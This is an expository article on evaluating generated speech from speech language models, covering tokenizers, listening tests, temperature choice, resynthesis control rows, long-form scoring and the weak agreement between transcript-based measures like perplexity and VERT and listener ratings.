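# Evaluating Generated Speech Without Large Listening Tests or Reliance on Transcripts

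## What speech language models produce and how listeners judge it

A speech language model is a neural network that generates spoken audio piece by piece, much as a text model predicts the next word of a sentence. Given a few seconds of speech, it can continue in the same way. Its output includes a voice, intonation, pauses, sometimes laughter, and the acoustics of a room, and any of these can be wrong even when the words are right. Evaluating such a model therefore means judging the sound as well as the words. The standard method is to pay people to listen, which takes too long and costs too much to repeat every time the model changes. Much of the research on evaluation aims to find calculations that can replace the listeners.

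Simpler voice assistants chain three systems. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the user's speech into text, a text model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* that this chain is slow, that errors accumulate from stage to stage, and that the intermediate text drops everything about the user's speech except the words. Speech language models avoid this chain. In *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply the term both to "pure" models, which learn the patterns of speech tokens alone, and to models that join a speech encoder to a text language model. The evaluation problem is the same for any of these systems that outputs audio.

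### From audio to tokens and back

A language model predicts items from a fixed list, so a sound wave must first be converted into such items. Later work builds on the design of GSLM, which Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*. GSLM has three parts, each trained separately and without text.

The tokenizer comes first. Its best-performing version uses HuBERT, a network that learned from unlabelled speech by filling in masked stretches, to turn every 20 milliseconds of a recording into a vector of 768 numbers. A clustering algorithm has already sorted many such vectors into 50, 100 or 200 numbered groups, and the tokenizer replaces each new vector with the number of its nearest group. These group numbers are the tokens, and three seconds of speech produce 150 of them. The researchers then deleted immediate repeats,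 so that 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 became 10 11 21 32 21. This helped the language model but removed the record of how long each sound lasted.

The language model, trained on 6,000 hours of tokenized audiobooks, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.3, one version of GSLM got stuck repeating "the property the property the property", and at 1.5 it babbled.

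Finally, the vocoder turns the tokens back into a waveform. GSLM's synthesizer was trained on recordings of a single reader, so its continuations were in that reader's voice no matter who spoke the prompt.

Speech language models still use the same three parts. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) replaced the single row of tokens with six parallel rows taken from different layers of the encoder, and trained models of up to 6.5 billion parameters on up to 6 million hours of speech. The gains in vocabulary and grammar are large, but they acknowledge that their tokens do not explicitly preserve prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech), and they scored the generated continuations only after transcribing them.

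### What the tokens keep

Researchers call tokens like GSLM's "semantic tokens," although they mostly track which speech sounds occur and carry meaning only through the words those sounds form. Acoustic tokens come from a neural audio codec, a network that learns to compress a recording and then rebuild it faithfully. To do that, it has to preserve everything audible in the recording, including the speaker's voice and background noise.

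One token per time step is too coarse for this, so codecs use several. The first is a rough approximation, the second encodes the error left by the first, and each later token encodes the error that still remains. According to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), Mimi, the codec inside the dialogue model Moshi, turns 24,000 audio samples a second into 12.5 frames of eight tokens each, or 100 tokens a second. Mimi is a hybrid because its designers trained the first token of each frame to hold semantic information and the other seven to hold acoustic detail.

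Acoustic tokens carry this detail but line up only weakly with text, which *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) notes makes words and grammar harder to model. Many models therefore use both semantic and acoustic tokens. *AudioLM* (2022) generated the semantic tokens for the whole continuation first, then generated acoustic tokens to match both them and the prompt. It could continue in an unfamiliar speaker's voice from a three-second sample. Llama-Mimi, a 2025 model, puts both types into one long sequence. Other models generate continuous vectors instead of discrete tokens, including the one described in *FireRedAudio* (2026). This leaves fewer token probabilities for an evaluator to inspect.

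*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) reports listeners' ratings of 450 recorded continuations, each scored from 1 to 5 by five people. Listeners rated Llama-Mimi much higher than GSLM at keeping the same speaker, with averages of 4.14 and 1.94. GSLM's average rose to 2.76 on items about the speaker's gender, presumably because its one fixed voice is sometimes the right gender. All the models scored poorly on background sound, where even Llama-Mimi averaged only about 2.2. A model may fail to continue the background sound even when its tokens can represent it.

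It is less clear whether semantic tokens preserve prosody. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) warns that simple clustering is likely to discard it. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) tested this by raising the pitch or loudness of single words in recordings and counting how many tokens changed. With HuBERT-style encoders, stressing one word changed that word's tokens more than stressing the whole sentence equally did, so the tokens retain some trace of relative emphasis. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the label "semantic" whether a model is sensitive to intonation.

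### Continuing a prompt and reading a text aloud

Most methods for evaluating synthetic speech were developed for text-to-speech, where the words are given. Even then, there is more than one right way to say a sentence. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, gives the example "I like apples", where a speaker might stress any one of the three words and the text does not specify which. Still, the evaluator knows what the words should be, can count the ones that came out wrong, and often has a recording of a person reading the same sentence.

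In speech continuation, the model has no script. It receives, say, three seconds of an audiobook and generates both the words and the delivery of the next ten. Even if a recording of what the original speaker said next exists, it is only one of many acceptable continuations, and a good one may share hardly any words with it. The new speech should match the speaker, mood and room of the prompt unless the content explains a change. The prompt therefore gives the evaluator a reference for how the speech should sound, but not for what it should contain.

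### What can be good or bad in the output

de Seyssel and Dhekane (2025), in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, sort speech evaluations by the aspect they measure, separating among other things linguistic form, understanding, the speaker's identity, expression and the fidelity of the signal. For generated speech a slightly coarser division will do.

The first properties to judge are words and meaning, which include whether the sounds form real words, the words form sentences, and the sentences follow from the prompt. The next is prosody, since a grammatical continuation can still pause in the middle of a phrase, stress "the", or end a statement with the rising pitch of a question. Emotion and voice can fail separately. Given a sad prompt, a model may keep the speaker's voice but lose the sadness, or keep the sadness but drift into another person's voice halfway through. The last properties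 are recording quality, which covers clicks, metallic buzz and muffling, and background, such as room echo or traffic. A cleaner recording can make the result worse. If the prompt has street noise and the continuation has studio silence, each may sound fine alone, but the join will sound wrong.

A plain transcript covers the first group and almost nothing of the rest. Suppose the prompt is a parent talking warmly about a child's first concert, and the model continues with "Oh, she was wonderful." It could say this sincerely, with a lively rise on "wonderful", or sarcastically, drawn out and flat. Any competent recogniser will transcribe both versions as the same four words, so any score based only on those words will be identical, whether it is an error count, the sentence's probability or a text model's grade. A listener would accept the sincere version and find the sarcastic one bizarre,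 perhaps cruel.

### How listening tests work

In the usual test, people rate recordings one at a time on a five-point scale, and the average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS). What the score measures depends on the question listeners are asked, which is usually how natural the speech sounds. King points out that experimenters seldom define "natural", so listeners are likely to let audio quality affect their ratings.

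Speech language models also need a rating for content. Lakhotia and colleagues added a meaningfulness score, with listeners judging grammar and sense on the same five-point scale. They had at least 15 people rate each of 100 samples per model, and later suspected that raters could not fully separate whether the speech made sense from whether they could make out the words. Later instructions tell raters to keep such judgments apart. *A Variational Framework for Improving Naturalness in Generative Spoken Language Models* (2025) uses one question that tells raters to consider grammar and content and disregard naturalness, and another that asks only how human-like the speech sounds.

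Small choices in a listening test's instructions determine which faults lower the score. In the *StreamAlign* (2026) test, three raters hear the prompt, a beep and then the continuation, and give one overall score for naturalness and how well the prompt's prosody carries over. They are told to ignore any change of speaker, so a model that switched voices at the beep would not lose points for it.

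In a pairwise comparison, listeners hear two recordings and choose the better one, or rate how much better or worse one is than the other, often on a scale from −3 to 3 (a comparative MOS). A similar test plays a reference recording and asks whether a second sample could be from the same speaker. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) adds best-worst scaling, where listeners choose the best and worst of a small set, and MUSHRA-style tests, where they rate several systems' versions side by side. Direct comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, and 20 systems make 190 pairs.

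### Why scores from different tests do not compare

In 2018, Tacotron 2's developers reported a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.53 for the text-to-speech system, close to the score for natural speech. A 2020 study gave it 4.20, and a 2022 study gave it 3.01. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) collects these figures and notes the apparent decline. The tests differed in listeners, sentences and much else, so the decline has no single explanation. The paper isolates one likely cause, which is that listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, so a system's score depends on the other systems in the test.

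One study started from a large test that had rated 187 systems together, then re-tested the best half, the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11, five of which were recordings of real people. The ratings of the weaker systems in each group fell. One system's rating dropped by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, even though its recordings hadn't changed. The narrowest test also found 25 statistically significant differences among the top 11 systems, compared with two in the original test.

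Human speech has no fixed score. Real recordings scored 4.83 and 4.30 on two datasets when Lakhotia and colleagues asked about intelligibility, and 3.70 in a 2025 test that asked about naturalness and included noisy recordings and children. King advises disregarding any comparison of MOS values across tests. Pairwise results do not carry over between tests either. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model beats last month's has to include both in the new test.

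### The cost of repeating a test

That requirement makes listening tests expensive during development. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) compared 20 text-to-speech systems using 200 listeners recruited online, each paid 10 dollars for a session with a median length of 32 minutes. The test took about 107 hours of listening and produced 11,846 ratings for 2,000 dollars, or roughly 17 cents each, before any platform fee.

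That is cheap for one publication, but repeating the whole test for each of 100 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, would cost 200,000 dollars and take 20,000 listening sessions. A smaller test could have listeners rate only the new checkpoint, the previous one, a fixed older model and some real speech. At about 100 dollars for each of the four, the cost per system in the original study, this would come to 400 dollars a round and 40,000 for the training run. Testing all 100 checkpoints together after training would cost about 10,000 dollars, but the results would come too late to change the run.

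The MOS values in the 20-system study had margins of error of about 0.15 points either way, and neighbouring checkpoints may well differ by less than that. Halving the margin takes about four times as many ratings. Those ratings would cover only one training run, and most projects need many.

### The calculations behind the substitutes

Automatic measures cost almost nothing to repeat. Most of them rest on a few pieces of arithmetic.

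Negative log-likelihood expresses how improbable a model finds a sequence of tokens. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Take three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here exactly 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability were 1/1000 instead, perplexity would rise to 20, so a single surprise can dominate a short sequence. Lakhotia and colleagues caution that these values depend on how many tokens a model has and how long each lasts. Models with different tokenizers can't be ranked by them directly.

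An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a recording, such that similar recordings get nearby vectors. "Similar" means whatever the network learned to pick out. A network trained to recognise speakers should place one person's laughing and crying close together, and a network trained on emotion should not. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

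which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the sum. If the prompt's embedding is (3, 4) and the continuation's is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A continuation at (4, −3) would score 0.

Correlation shows how well an automatic measure agrees with listeners. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely their rankings of the models match. Both run from −1 to 1. Suppose listeners give four models scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an automatic measure gives them 10, 20, 30 and 100. The rankings match, so Spearman is 1, but Pearson is 0.89 because the last automatic score is far above the line through the other three. If the automatic scores for the top two models were swapped,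 Spearman would fall to 0.8 and Pearson to 0.44.

A correlation also depends on whether it compares systems or individual recordings. A system-level correlation first averages all the scores for each system, which smooths out much of the noise in single ratings. When Cooper and Yamagishi re-tested the top half of their systems, listeners' new ratings of the 11 best correlated with listeners' old ones at 0.85 by system, but at only 0.53 by recording. With four to eight ratings per recording, one panel of listeners could not predict another's opinion of a single recording much better than that, so it would be unreasonable to expect more of an automatic measure.

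## Preparing the recordings to be scored

Before computing scores, an evaluator has to decide which prompts to use, how long the continuations should be, how randomly the model should pick its tokens, and which real recordings to score alongside the output. These choices can change which model scores best.

### The usual protocol

Most prompts come from LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobooks cut into short utterances. The model is given the first three seconds of an utterance and generates about seven more, and the evaluator scores only the generated part. Park, Salazar and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models*, call this the standard benchmark since GSLM. The utterances average about 10 seconds, so there is little real speech to compare with longer continuations. LibriSpeech's test chapters are not in Libri-Light, the audiobook collection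 that many speech language models train on, so those models have not been trained on the real continuations.

Details vary between labs. *WavSLM* (2026) uses the first half of each utterance as the prompt and generates a continuation of the same duration. It generates five continuations per prompt and averages their scores, since a single random continuation may be unusually good or bad.

A cut at exactly three seconds often lands inside a word. The model then has to finish the word, and the transcript of its continuation starts with a fragment. Higuchi and colleagues move the cut to the nearest word boundary, which they find by aligning the recording with its transcript. Chou, Zhou and Livescu do the same in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026). After generation, they also remove the prompt from the transcript so that the real speech in the prompt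 cannot raise the score.

Sometimes a model produces no continuation. If the first three seconds, which serve as the prompt, happen to form a complete sentence, the model may stop there. In one study, each model produced a continuation for about 94% of prompts, but only about 80% of prompts had one from every model, and the comparison used only those. This is fair in that every model faces the same prompts, but it discards the cases where a model failed to speak, so an evaluator should report the share of empty outputs next to the scores.

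Silence causes a similar problem. Chou and colleagues made silent tokens less likely during generation because their speech-only models sometimes produced long gaps. That makes sense in a study of other properties, but someone testing a product should leave the silences in unless the product has the same correction.

### What short audiobook clips cannot show

In AudioLM's listening test, people could not tell its seven-second continuations from the real ones. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the test has become too easy. A model can sound human for seven seconds and still become incoherent, change its voice or start repeating itself after a minute.

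Audiobook speech is also unusually clean. One person reads prepared sentences in a quiet room, with few hesitations and no interruptions or traffic noise. Hsu and colleagues reported low listener scores for background sound on a benchmark designed to test it. Clean audiobook prompts would not have exposed that weakness.

The type of prompt can reverse a ranking. Chou and colleagues trained the same speech-only design on three datasets: synthetic speech, varied real-world recordings, and audiobooks. They tested each model on all three kinds of prompt, using cosine similarity between speaker embeddings to check whether the voice stayed the same. On synthetic prompts, the synthetic-speech model led with 0.70, against 0.53 for the audiobook model and 0.44 for the real-world model. On real-world prompts, the synthetic-speech model came last with 0.36, and the real-world model led with 0.47. On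 audiobook prompts, the audiobook model led with 0.49. An evaluator who used only one kind of prompt would have picked the model trained on that kind, so at least some of the prompts should resemble the speech the model will be given in use.

### Choosing a temperature

Temperature changes the probabilities from which the program draws each token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the program draws it with probability

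$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen almost four times in five. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the least likely token is chosen almost one time in five.

GSLM's output ranged from repetition at a setting of 0.3 to babble at 1.5. In the transcripts of unprompted speech that Lakhotia and colleagues published, the passages at 0.7 were longer but covered very few topics, and both printed examples are garbled versions of the public-domain notice that opens many free audiobooks. At 1.0 the sentences were varied and loosely grammatical, such as one beginning "finally we ought to have a strong plan". The babble at 1.5 included "a licking streamy at her warm spot of half performed note".

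The same temperature affects models differently because it acts on single tokens, and tokens differ in number, duration and how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over them. A model that picks 100 tokens a second has four times as many chances to go wrong each second as one that picks 25. Lakhotia and colleagues found that the temperature at which a model's transcripts became as predictable as real text ranged from 0.2 to 0.65 across models. To match the diversity of real text, the models needed 1.1 to 1.4. Each model's usable range lies between its two temperatures, so a shared setting of 0.4 would suit one model and make another stutter.

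For their listening test, they chose a temperature for each model separately. They generated ten continuations of each of 1,000 prompts at each of 19 temperatures, and kept the temperature whose transcripts shared the most words and word pairs with what the reader actually said next. The chosen temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. Listeners in an earlier trial had tended to prefer lower temperatures, so a model could score higher by producing more predictable speech.

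Higuchi and colleagues instead match each model's repetition to that of real speech. They measure how often words and word pairs recur within the first 15 words of each continuation, divide each figure by the one for real speech, and average the two ratios. They then use the temperature at which the average equals 1. They find this temperature on one set of prompts and keep it fixed for the test set, so nobody can tune it to raise the final score.

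Their temperatures ranged from 1.20 to 1.59, which includes the temperature at which GSLM babbled. Such high temperatures probably work partly because they are combined with nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This excludes the many unlikely tokens that tend to be bad choices. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the other sampling settings.

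Repetition generally rose with temperature over the range that Higuchi and colleagues tried, which is also not what the GSLM examples would suggest. Kando, Nakata and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Segmentation Width and Cluster Size on Speech Resynthesis*, had a related problem when they tried ten temperatures on many tokenizers. They expected higher temperatures to trade fluency for variety, but for several tokenizers the trade-off was not steady. They chose the temperature whose transcripts were closest to real text in both fluency and variety. Plotting the whole curve is worthwhile before trusting any rule that picks one point on it.

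Successive checkpoints of one model share a tokenizer, so a fixed temperature is easier to defend when comparing them. If users will get the model at a particular setting, that is the setting to test.

### Two control rows

If a model's continuations score 3.3 out of 5 for naturalness, the language model may have chosen poor tokens, or the synthesizer may make any tokens sound poor. Two extra rows in the results table help to distinguish between these causes.

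The first row gives the score of the original human recording over the same stretch of time as the continuation. For the second row, the evaluator converts that recording to tokens and straight back to sound without the language model, which researchers call resynthesis. The drop in score from the first row to the second is the loss from the codec, meaning here the tokenizer and synthesizer together. The remaining drop, from the second row to the continuation, comes from the language model.

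These figures are invented:

| Recording scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original human speech | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Same speech, resynthesized | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Generated continuation | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| *Codec loss* | *0.7* | *0.2* |
| *Language model loss* | *0.2* | *0.9* |

The two models' continuations score almost the same, but different components need improvement. Model A needs a better codec, since training its language model for another month would add perhaps 0.2 points. Model B's codec is already nearly transparent, so its language model is the part to improve.

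In Lakhotia and colleagues' intelligibility test, resynthesis alone, without a language model, lowered the score of LibriSpeech recordings from 4.30 to 3.85 with 200 HuBERT tokens (a loss of 0.45 points) and to 3.49 with 50 tokens (a loss of 0.81). On LJ Speech, a dataset with a single reader, resynthesis with 200 tokens lowered the score by 0.83 points, from 4.83 to 4.00. Because the loss depends so much on the recordings, the control rows have to use the same recordings as the prompts.

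Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that it often makes sense to check the codec first. The choice of tokenizer explained more of the difference between models than any other factor they examined, and they attribute most failures to preserve the voice or setting to information lost during encoding.

Kando and colleagues scored continuations only for tokenizers whose resynthesized speech had a word error rate below 5% and a predicted listener rating above 4. This filter removes broken tokenizers, but it can't rank the rest. Tokens covering 20 milliseconds generally gave the best resynthesis, but when listeners compared continuations for meaning, they preferred those made from 20-millisecond tokens over those made from 80-millisecond tokens only 56% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

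The subtraction is only approximate. A synthesizer that works well on tokens from real speech may do worse on the odd sequences that a language model produces, and its errors will then count against the language model. Timing errors can be misattributed too. Models that delete repeated tokens need a separate network to restore each sound's length. If the resynthesized row keeps the original lengths, that network's mistakes will look like the language model's, so the control should go through the same deletion and restoration. A codec that removes background hiss may even score above the original recording if the measure gives higher scores to clean sound.

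The same principle applies to other measures. Chou and colleagues compare the voice in a continuation with the voice in the resynthesized prompt, so that the codec has altered both. Park and colleagues recommend running speech recognition on the real recordings too, even though correct transcripts exist, because the transcripts of the generated speech will contain recognition errors.

### Scoring long recordings over time

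To test longer speech, Park and colleagues built LibriSpeech-Long. They took the uncut audiobook chapters behind LibriSpeech's development and test sets and joined neighbouring utterances into spans of up to four minutes. The main test set has 270 spans from 40 readers, averaging 198 seconds. The models receive the first 10 seconds of a span and continue the speech to the four-minute mark.

The researchers scored each minute separately because an average over four minutes would hide a model that starts well and then collapses. They took a five-second clip from every minute, at the same position for all models, and had listeners rate how natural it sounded while ignoring grammar and content. TWIST-1.3B, a speech language model built from a text model, scored 1.96 in the first minute, then 1.59, 1.40 and 1.36 in the next three. Real speech stayed between 4.09 and 4.12, so neither the listeners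 nor the choice of clips caused the decline.

TWIST was not designed to generate speech lasting several minutes. Park and colleagues found that the older models lapsed into noise or silence within a minute, so they repeatedly restarted each model, using the last three seconds of its output as the next prompt. Any fault in those three seconds carries over into the next stretch. The decline was measured on TWIST extended in this way, so it is little evidence of the model's quality on short clips. Rating separate five-second clips can also miss a gradual change in the voice between the first minute and the fourth, because every clip may still sound natural.

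To compare meaning, the researchers divided each transcript into 100-word pieces, each about 30 seconds of speech, and computed the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of each piece and the prompt. Counting words instead of seconds stops slow speech and long silences from affecting the comparison. The table below combines both measures. SpeechSSM-2B is the researchers' own model, designed for long recordings. At about 30 seconds per 100 words, words 600 to 700 come a little after the three-minute mark.

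| | Naturalness, first minute | Naturalness, fourth minute | Similarity, words 0–100 | Similarity, words 600–700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.531 | 0.464 |
| TWIST-1.3B | 1.96 | 1.36 | 0.499 | 0.420 |
| SpeechSSM-2B | 4.12 | 4.16 | 0.549 | 0.482 |
| Real speech | 4.12 | 4.09 | 0.556 | 0.498 |

Similarity also falls for real speech, because a story moves on from its opening. Generated speech should therefore match the curve for real speech. A model whose similarity stayed at 0.55 throughout might just be repeating itself.

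Some failures appear only when a model generates speech longer than the segments it was trained on. A Transformer version of SpeechSSM, trained on the same four-minute segments, scored 0.491 at words 600 to 700, slightly above the original SpeechSSM-2B. When both models continued to 16 minutes, the Transformer's score fell to 0.445 by words 1,800 to 1,900, while SpeechSSM-2B scored 0.470.

GSLM's row shows why one measure over time is not enough. Its similarity score stays close to SpeechSSM's, but listeners rated it about two points lower. GSLM often failed by producing noise, which lowered the listeners' ratings. The speech recogniser left the noise out of the transcript, so the similarity score was based only on the remaining words. One warning sign was that GSLM, unlike the other models, had not produced 1,900 words after 16 minutes. Counting the recognised words in each minute would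 catch this kind of failure without any listeners.

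## Scoring the transcript, and what the transcript leaves out

Once a speech recogniser has transcribed generated speech, an evaluator can apply any measure designed for text. Lakhotia and colleagues based their automatic evaluation of GSLM on this idea, and papers on speech language models still routinely report such scores. Transcription also avoids the problem of incompatible tokens, because it converts every model's output into ordinary words.

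### Error rates

Word error rate compares a transcript with a text known to be correct. A program aligns the two, counts the substituted, missing and extra words, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text. If "she opened the old door" is transcribed as "she open the door", there is one substitution and one missing word out of five, so the error rate is 40%. The same calculation on letters gives a character error rate, and on phones (individual speech sounds) a phone error rate.

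A continuation has no correct text, so for speech language models these rates mostly apply to the resynthesized control recordings. Lakhotia and colleagues' main measure was a phone error rate from a recogniser with no language model. An ordinary recogniser favours likely words, so it can correct a garbled sound and hide the fault. Human listeners do the same, so the researchers thought the character error rate from an ordinary recogniser was probably closer to what people experience.

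On LibriSpeech, resynthesis with 200 HuBERT tokens gave a phone error rate of 11.1%, against 16.7% with 50 tokens. Human transcribers got 10.8% of the characters wrong with 200 tokens and 13.1% with 50. Within one dataset, the automatic error rates and the human scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 across models. Between datasets, the correlation fell as low as 0.79.

An error rate also depends on how hard the speaker is to recognise. Kim, Agarwal and Cerina (2026), in *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation*, ran a small recogniser, Whisper-tiny, on four text-to-speech systems and on real recordings from the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets. The real speech had a word error rate of 18.4%, worse than all four systems, which ranged from 11.5% to 17.6%. Yet listeners rated real speech the most natural, at 4.52 against 3.63 to 4.25 for the systems. On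 the easier test set real speech had the lowest error rate, so the harder recordings explain its high error rate on the other set. A model that faithfully continues a strong accent or a noisy room may therefore get a worse error rate than one that switches to a clear studio voice.

### Perplexity of the transcript

An evaluator can score the words of a continuation without a correct text by computing the transcript's perplexity under a text language model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the words are, which gives a rough indication of fluency and sense. "The dog chased the cat" should have a much lower perplexity than "dog the of chased seven". Chou and colleagues use perplexity to compare text-only, speech-only and mixed models on one scale.

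The transcript's score depends heavily on the recogniser and the text model, and nearly every paper uses a different pair. Two recent examples are *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) and *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026).

| Work | Recogniser | Text model that scores the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Lakhotia and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Transformer trained on news |
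| Park and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 Base | Gemma-2B |
| *Scaling Analysis* | Whisper large-v3-turbo | Llama-3.2-1B |
| *WavSLM* | Whisper large-v3 | GPT-2 large |
| Kando and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| *Distilling Text LMs* | Whisper small.en | OLMo-3 7B |

*Distilling Text LMs* gives the text model the prompt as context but scores only the continuation. *WavSLM* computes perplexity on the prompt and continuation together, so part of each score comes from the prompt, which is real speech.

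Perplexity also depends on clip length. For real speech, Park and colleagues report a log perplexity of 5.63 over seven-second continuations and 3.61 over continuations of up to four minutes, which correspond to perplexities of about 279 and 37 if the logarithms are natural. The readers were no more fluent in the long recordings. A text model predicts better with more context, and a word cut off at the end of a clip raises perplexity more when the clip is short. Perplexities are comparable only when the recogniser, text model and clip length all match, and even then they mean little without the value for real speech.

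Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a lower perplexity is not always better. *Align-SLM* (2024) describes a training method that generates several continuations of a prompt and uses perplexity to pick a good one and a bad one. The method first has to exclude the most repetitive continuations from the good ones, because naive repetition gets an extremely low perplexity. Bland text also lowers perplexity, though to a lesser degree. Real stories introduce new names and turn in unexpected directions, which are harder for a text model to predict. The sensible target is therefore the perplexity of real speech, and a model that scores well below it is worth examining more closely.

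### Repetition and variety

Auto-BLEU measures repetition within a single continuation. For sequences of $k$ words, it is

$$\text{auto-BLEU}_k = \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-word sequences that also occur elsewhere in the continuation}}{\text{number of all } k\text{-word sequences in the continuation}}.$$

Lakhotia and colleagues compute this for single words and for word pairs, then take the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product).

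One GSLM sample generated at a temperature of 0.3 ends "by jason downy the property the property the property". Six of these nine words occur more than once ("the" and "property", three times each), which gives 6/9, or 0.67. Five of the eight word pairs occur more than once ("the property" three times and "property the" twice), which gives 5/8, or 0.63. The auto-BLEU is the geometric mean of the two, 0.65. An ordinary nine-word sentence such as "the dog ran across the road to the park" scores 0.33 on single words because it uses "the" three times, but no pair recurs, so its auto-BLEU is 0.

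Self-BLEU measures repetition across continuations. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, counts the word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. Self-BLEU treats each continuation in turn as the translation and the others as the references, so a high value means that the model keeps producing similar text. Lakhotia and colleagues also needed a score for stuttering within each sentence because, for some models, self-BLEU stopped rising at low temperatures while that stuttering kept getting worse.

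They combined the two into VERT, a contraction of "diversity", which is again a geometric mean:

$$\text{VERT} = \sqrt{\text{self-BLEU} \times \text{auto-BLEU}}.$$

Lower values mean more variety. A self-BLEU of 0.4 and an auto-BLEU of 0.1 give a VERT of 0.2. But because VERT multiplies the two scores, a zero in one hides a bad value in the other. Suppose a model answers every prompt with "she opened the old door". Its self-BLEU is 1, the worst possible, but its auto-BLEU is 0 because no word recurs within the sentence. Its VERT is therefore also 0, which indicates perfect variety. It's safer to report the two parts separately.

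Lowering the temperature generally lowers a model's perplexity and raises its VERT, so plotting one against the other over a range of temperatures gives a curve. Real text is a single point on the same plot, with a perplexity of 154.5 and a VERT of 19.4% in the GSLM experiments. The model's score is the area under its curve between two points, the one where its perplexity equals that of real text and the one where its VERT does. A smaller area means that the model came closer to real text.

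Prompted continuations from GSLM with 100 HuBERT tokens had a perplexity of 251 when they were as varied as real text, and a VERT of 33.7 when their perplexity matched real text's. The area was 5.9, compared with 206 for the same design with 100 wav2vec 2.0 tokens. The area calculation fails if a curve never reaches an anchor or doubles back on itself, as some of Kando and colleagues' curves did.

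### Agreement with listeners, and how it broke down

In 2021 these measures looked like good substitutes for listeners. Lakhotia and colleagues' meaningfulness ratings, averaged for each model, had absolute correlations of 0.92 with perplexity, 0.87 with the area and 0.75 with VERT.

But those models differed enormously. Some produced recognisable sentences and others mostly babble, with ratings for prompted speech from 1.9 to 4.3 and perplexities from 251 to 1,106. Most sensible measures would separate models that far apart. For prompted speech, the published figures for the nine GSLM variants give a correlation of about 0.89 between perplexity and meaningfulness. Without the three wav2vec 2.0 variants, which had by far the highest perplexities, it drops to about 0.65. For unprompted speech, the remaining six variants still give 0.93, so the evidence from this few models is more unstable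 than negative.

In *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models*, which introduced TWIST, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2023) found that transcript perplexity and auto-BLEU varied a great deal in preliminary tests. They attributed this to factors including the vocoder, recognition errors and random sampling, and relied on human ratings instead.

In a larger comparison in 2026, Kando and colleagues collected meaningfulness ratings for 21 tokenizer settings, with 50 recordings per setting and ten raters per recording. The rank correlation with these ratings was −0.105 for perplexity and 0.031 for VERT. A negative correlation is the right direction for perplexity. They do not state whether they correlated settings or individual recordings, but it was almost certainly recordings, because they mark −0.105 as statistically significant and so weak a correlation could not be significant with only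 21 points. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.92 from 2021, which compared averages. However, it means perplexity is close to useless for deciding which of two recordings makes more sense.

Kando and colleagues also measured the synthesizer's influence by converting the same generated tokens to speech with two different synthesizers. The model rankings from the two correlated at only 0.76 by perplexity and 0.80 by VERT. They consider the effect limited, but it is large enough to reorder models with similar scores, such as the checkpoints an evaluator compares.

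Perplexity fails most clearly in Park and colleagues' four-minute test. SpeechSSM-9B, the larger version of their model, had a log-perplexity of 3.57, slightly better than the 3.61 of real speech. But when a language model compared its transcripts with those of the real recordings, SpeechSSM-9B won none of the comparisons. One of the smaller model's continuations contains the sentence "The great buildings resembled the pile of beer". The grammar is fine and each phrase is plausible, so the text can get a good perplexity score even though it doesn't tell a coherent story.

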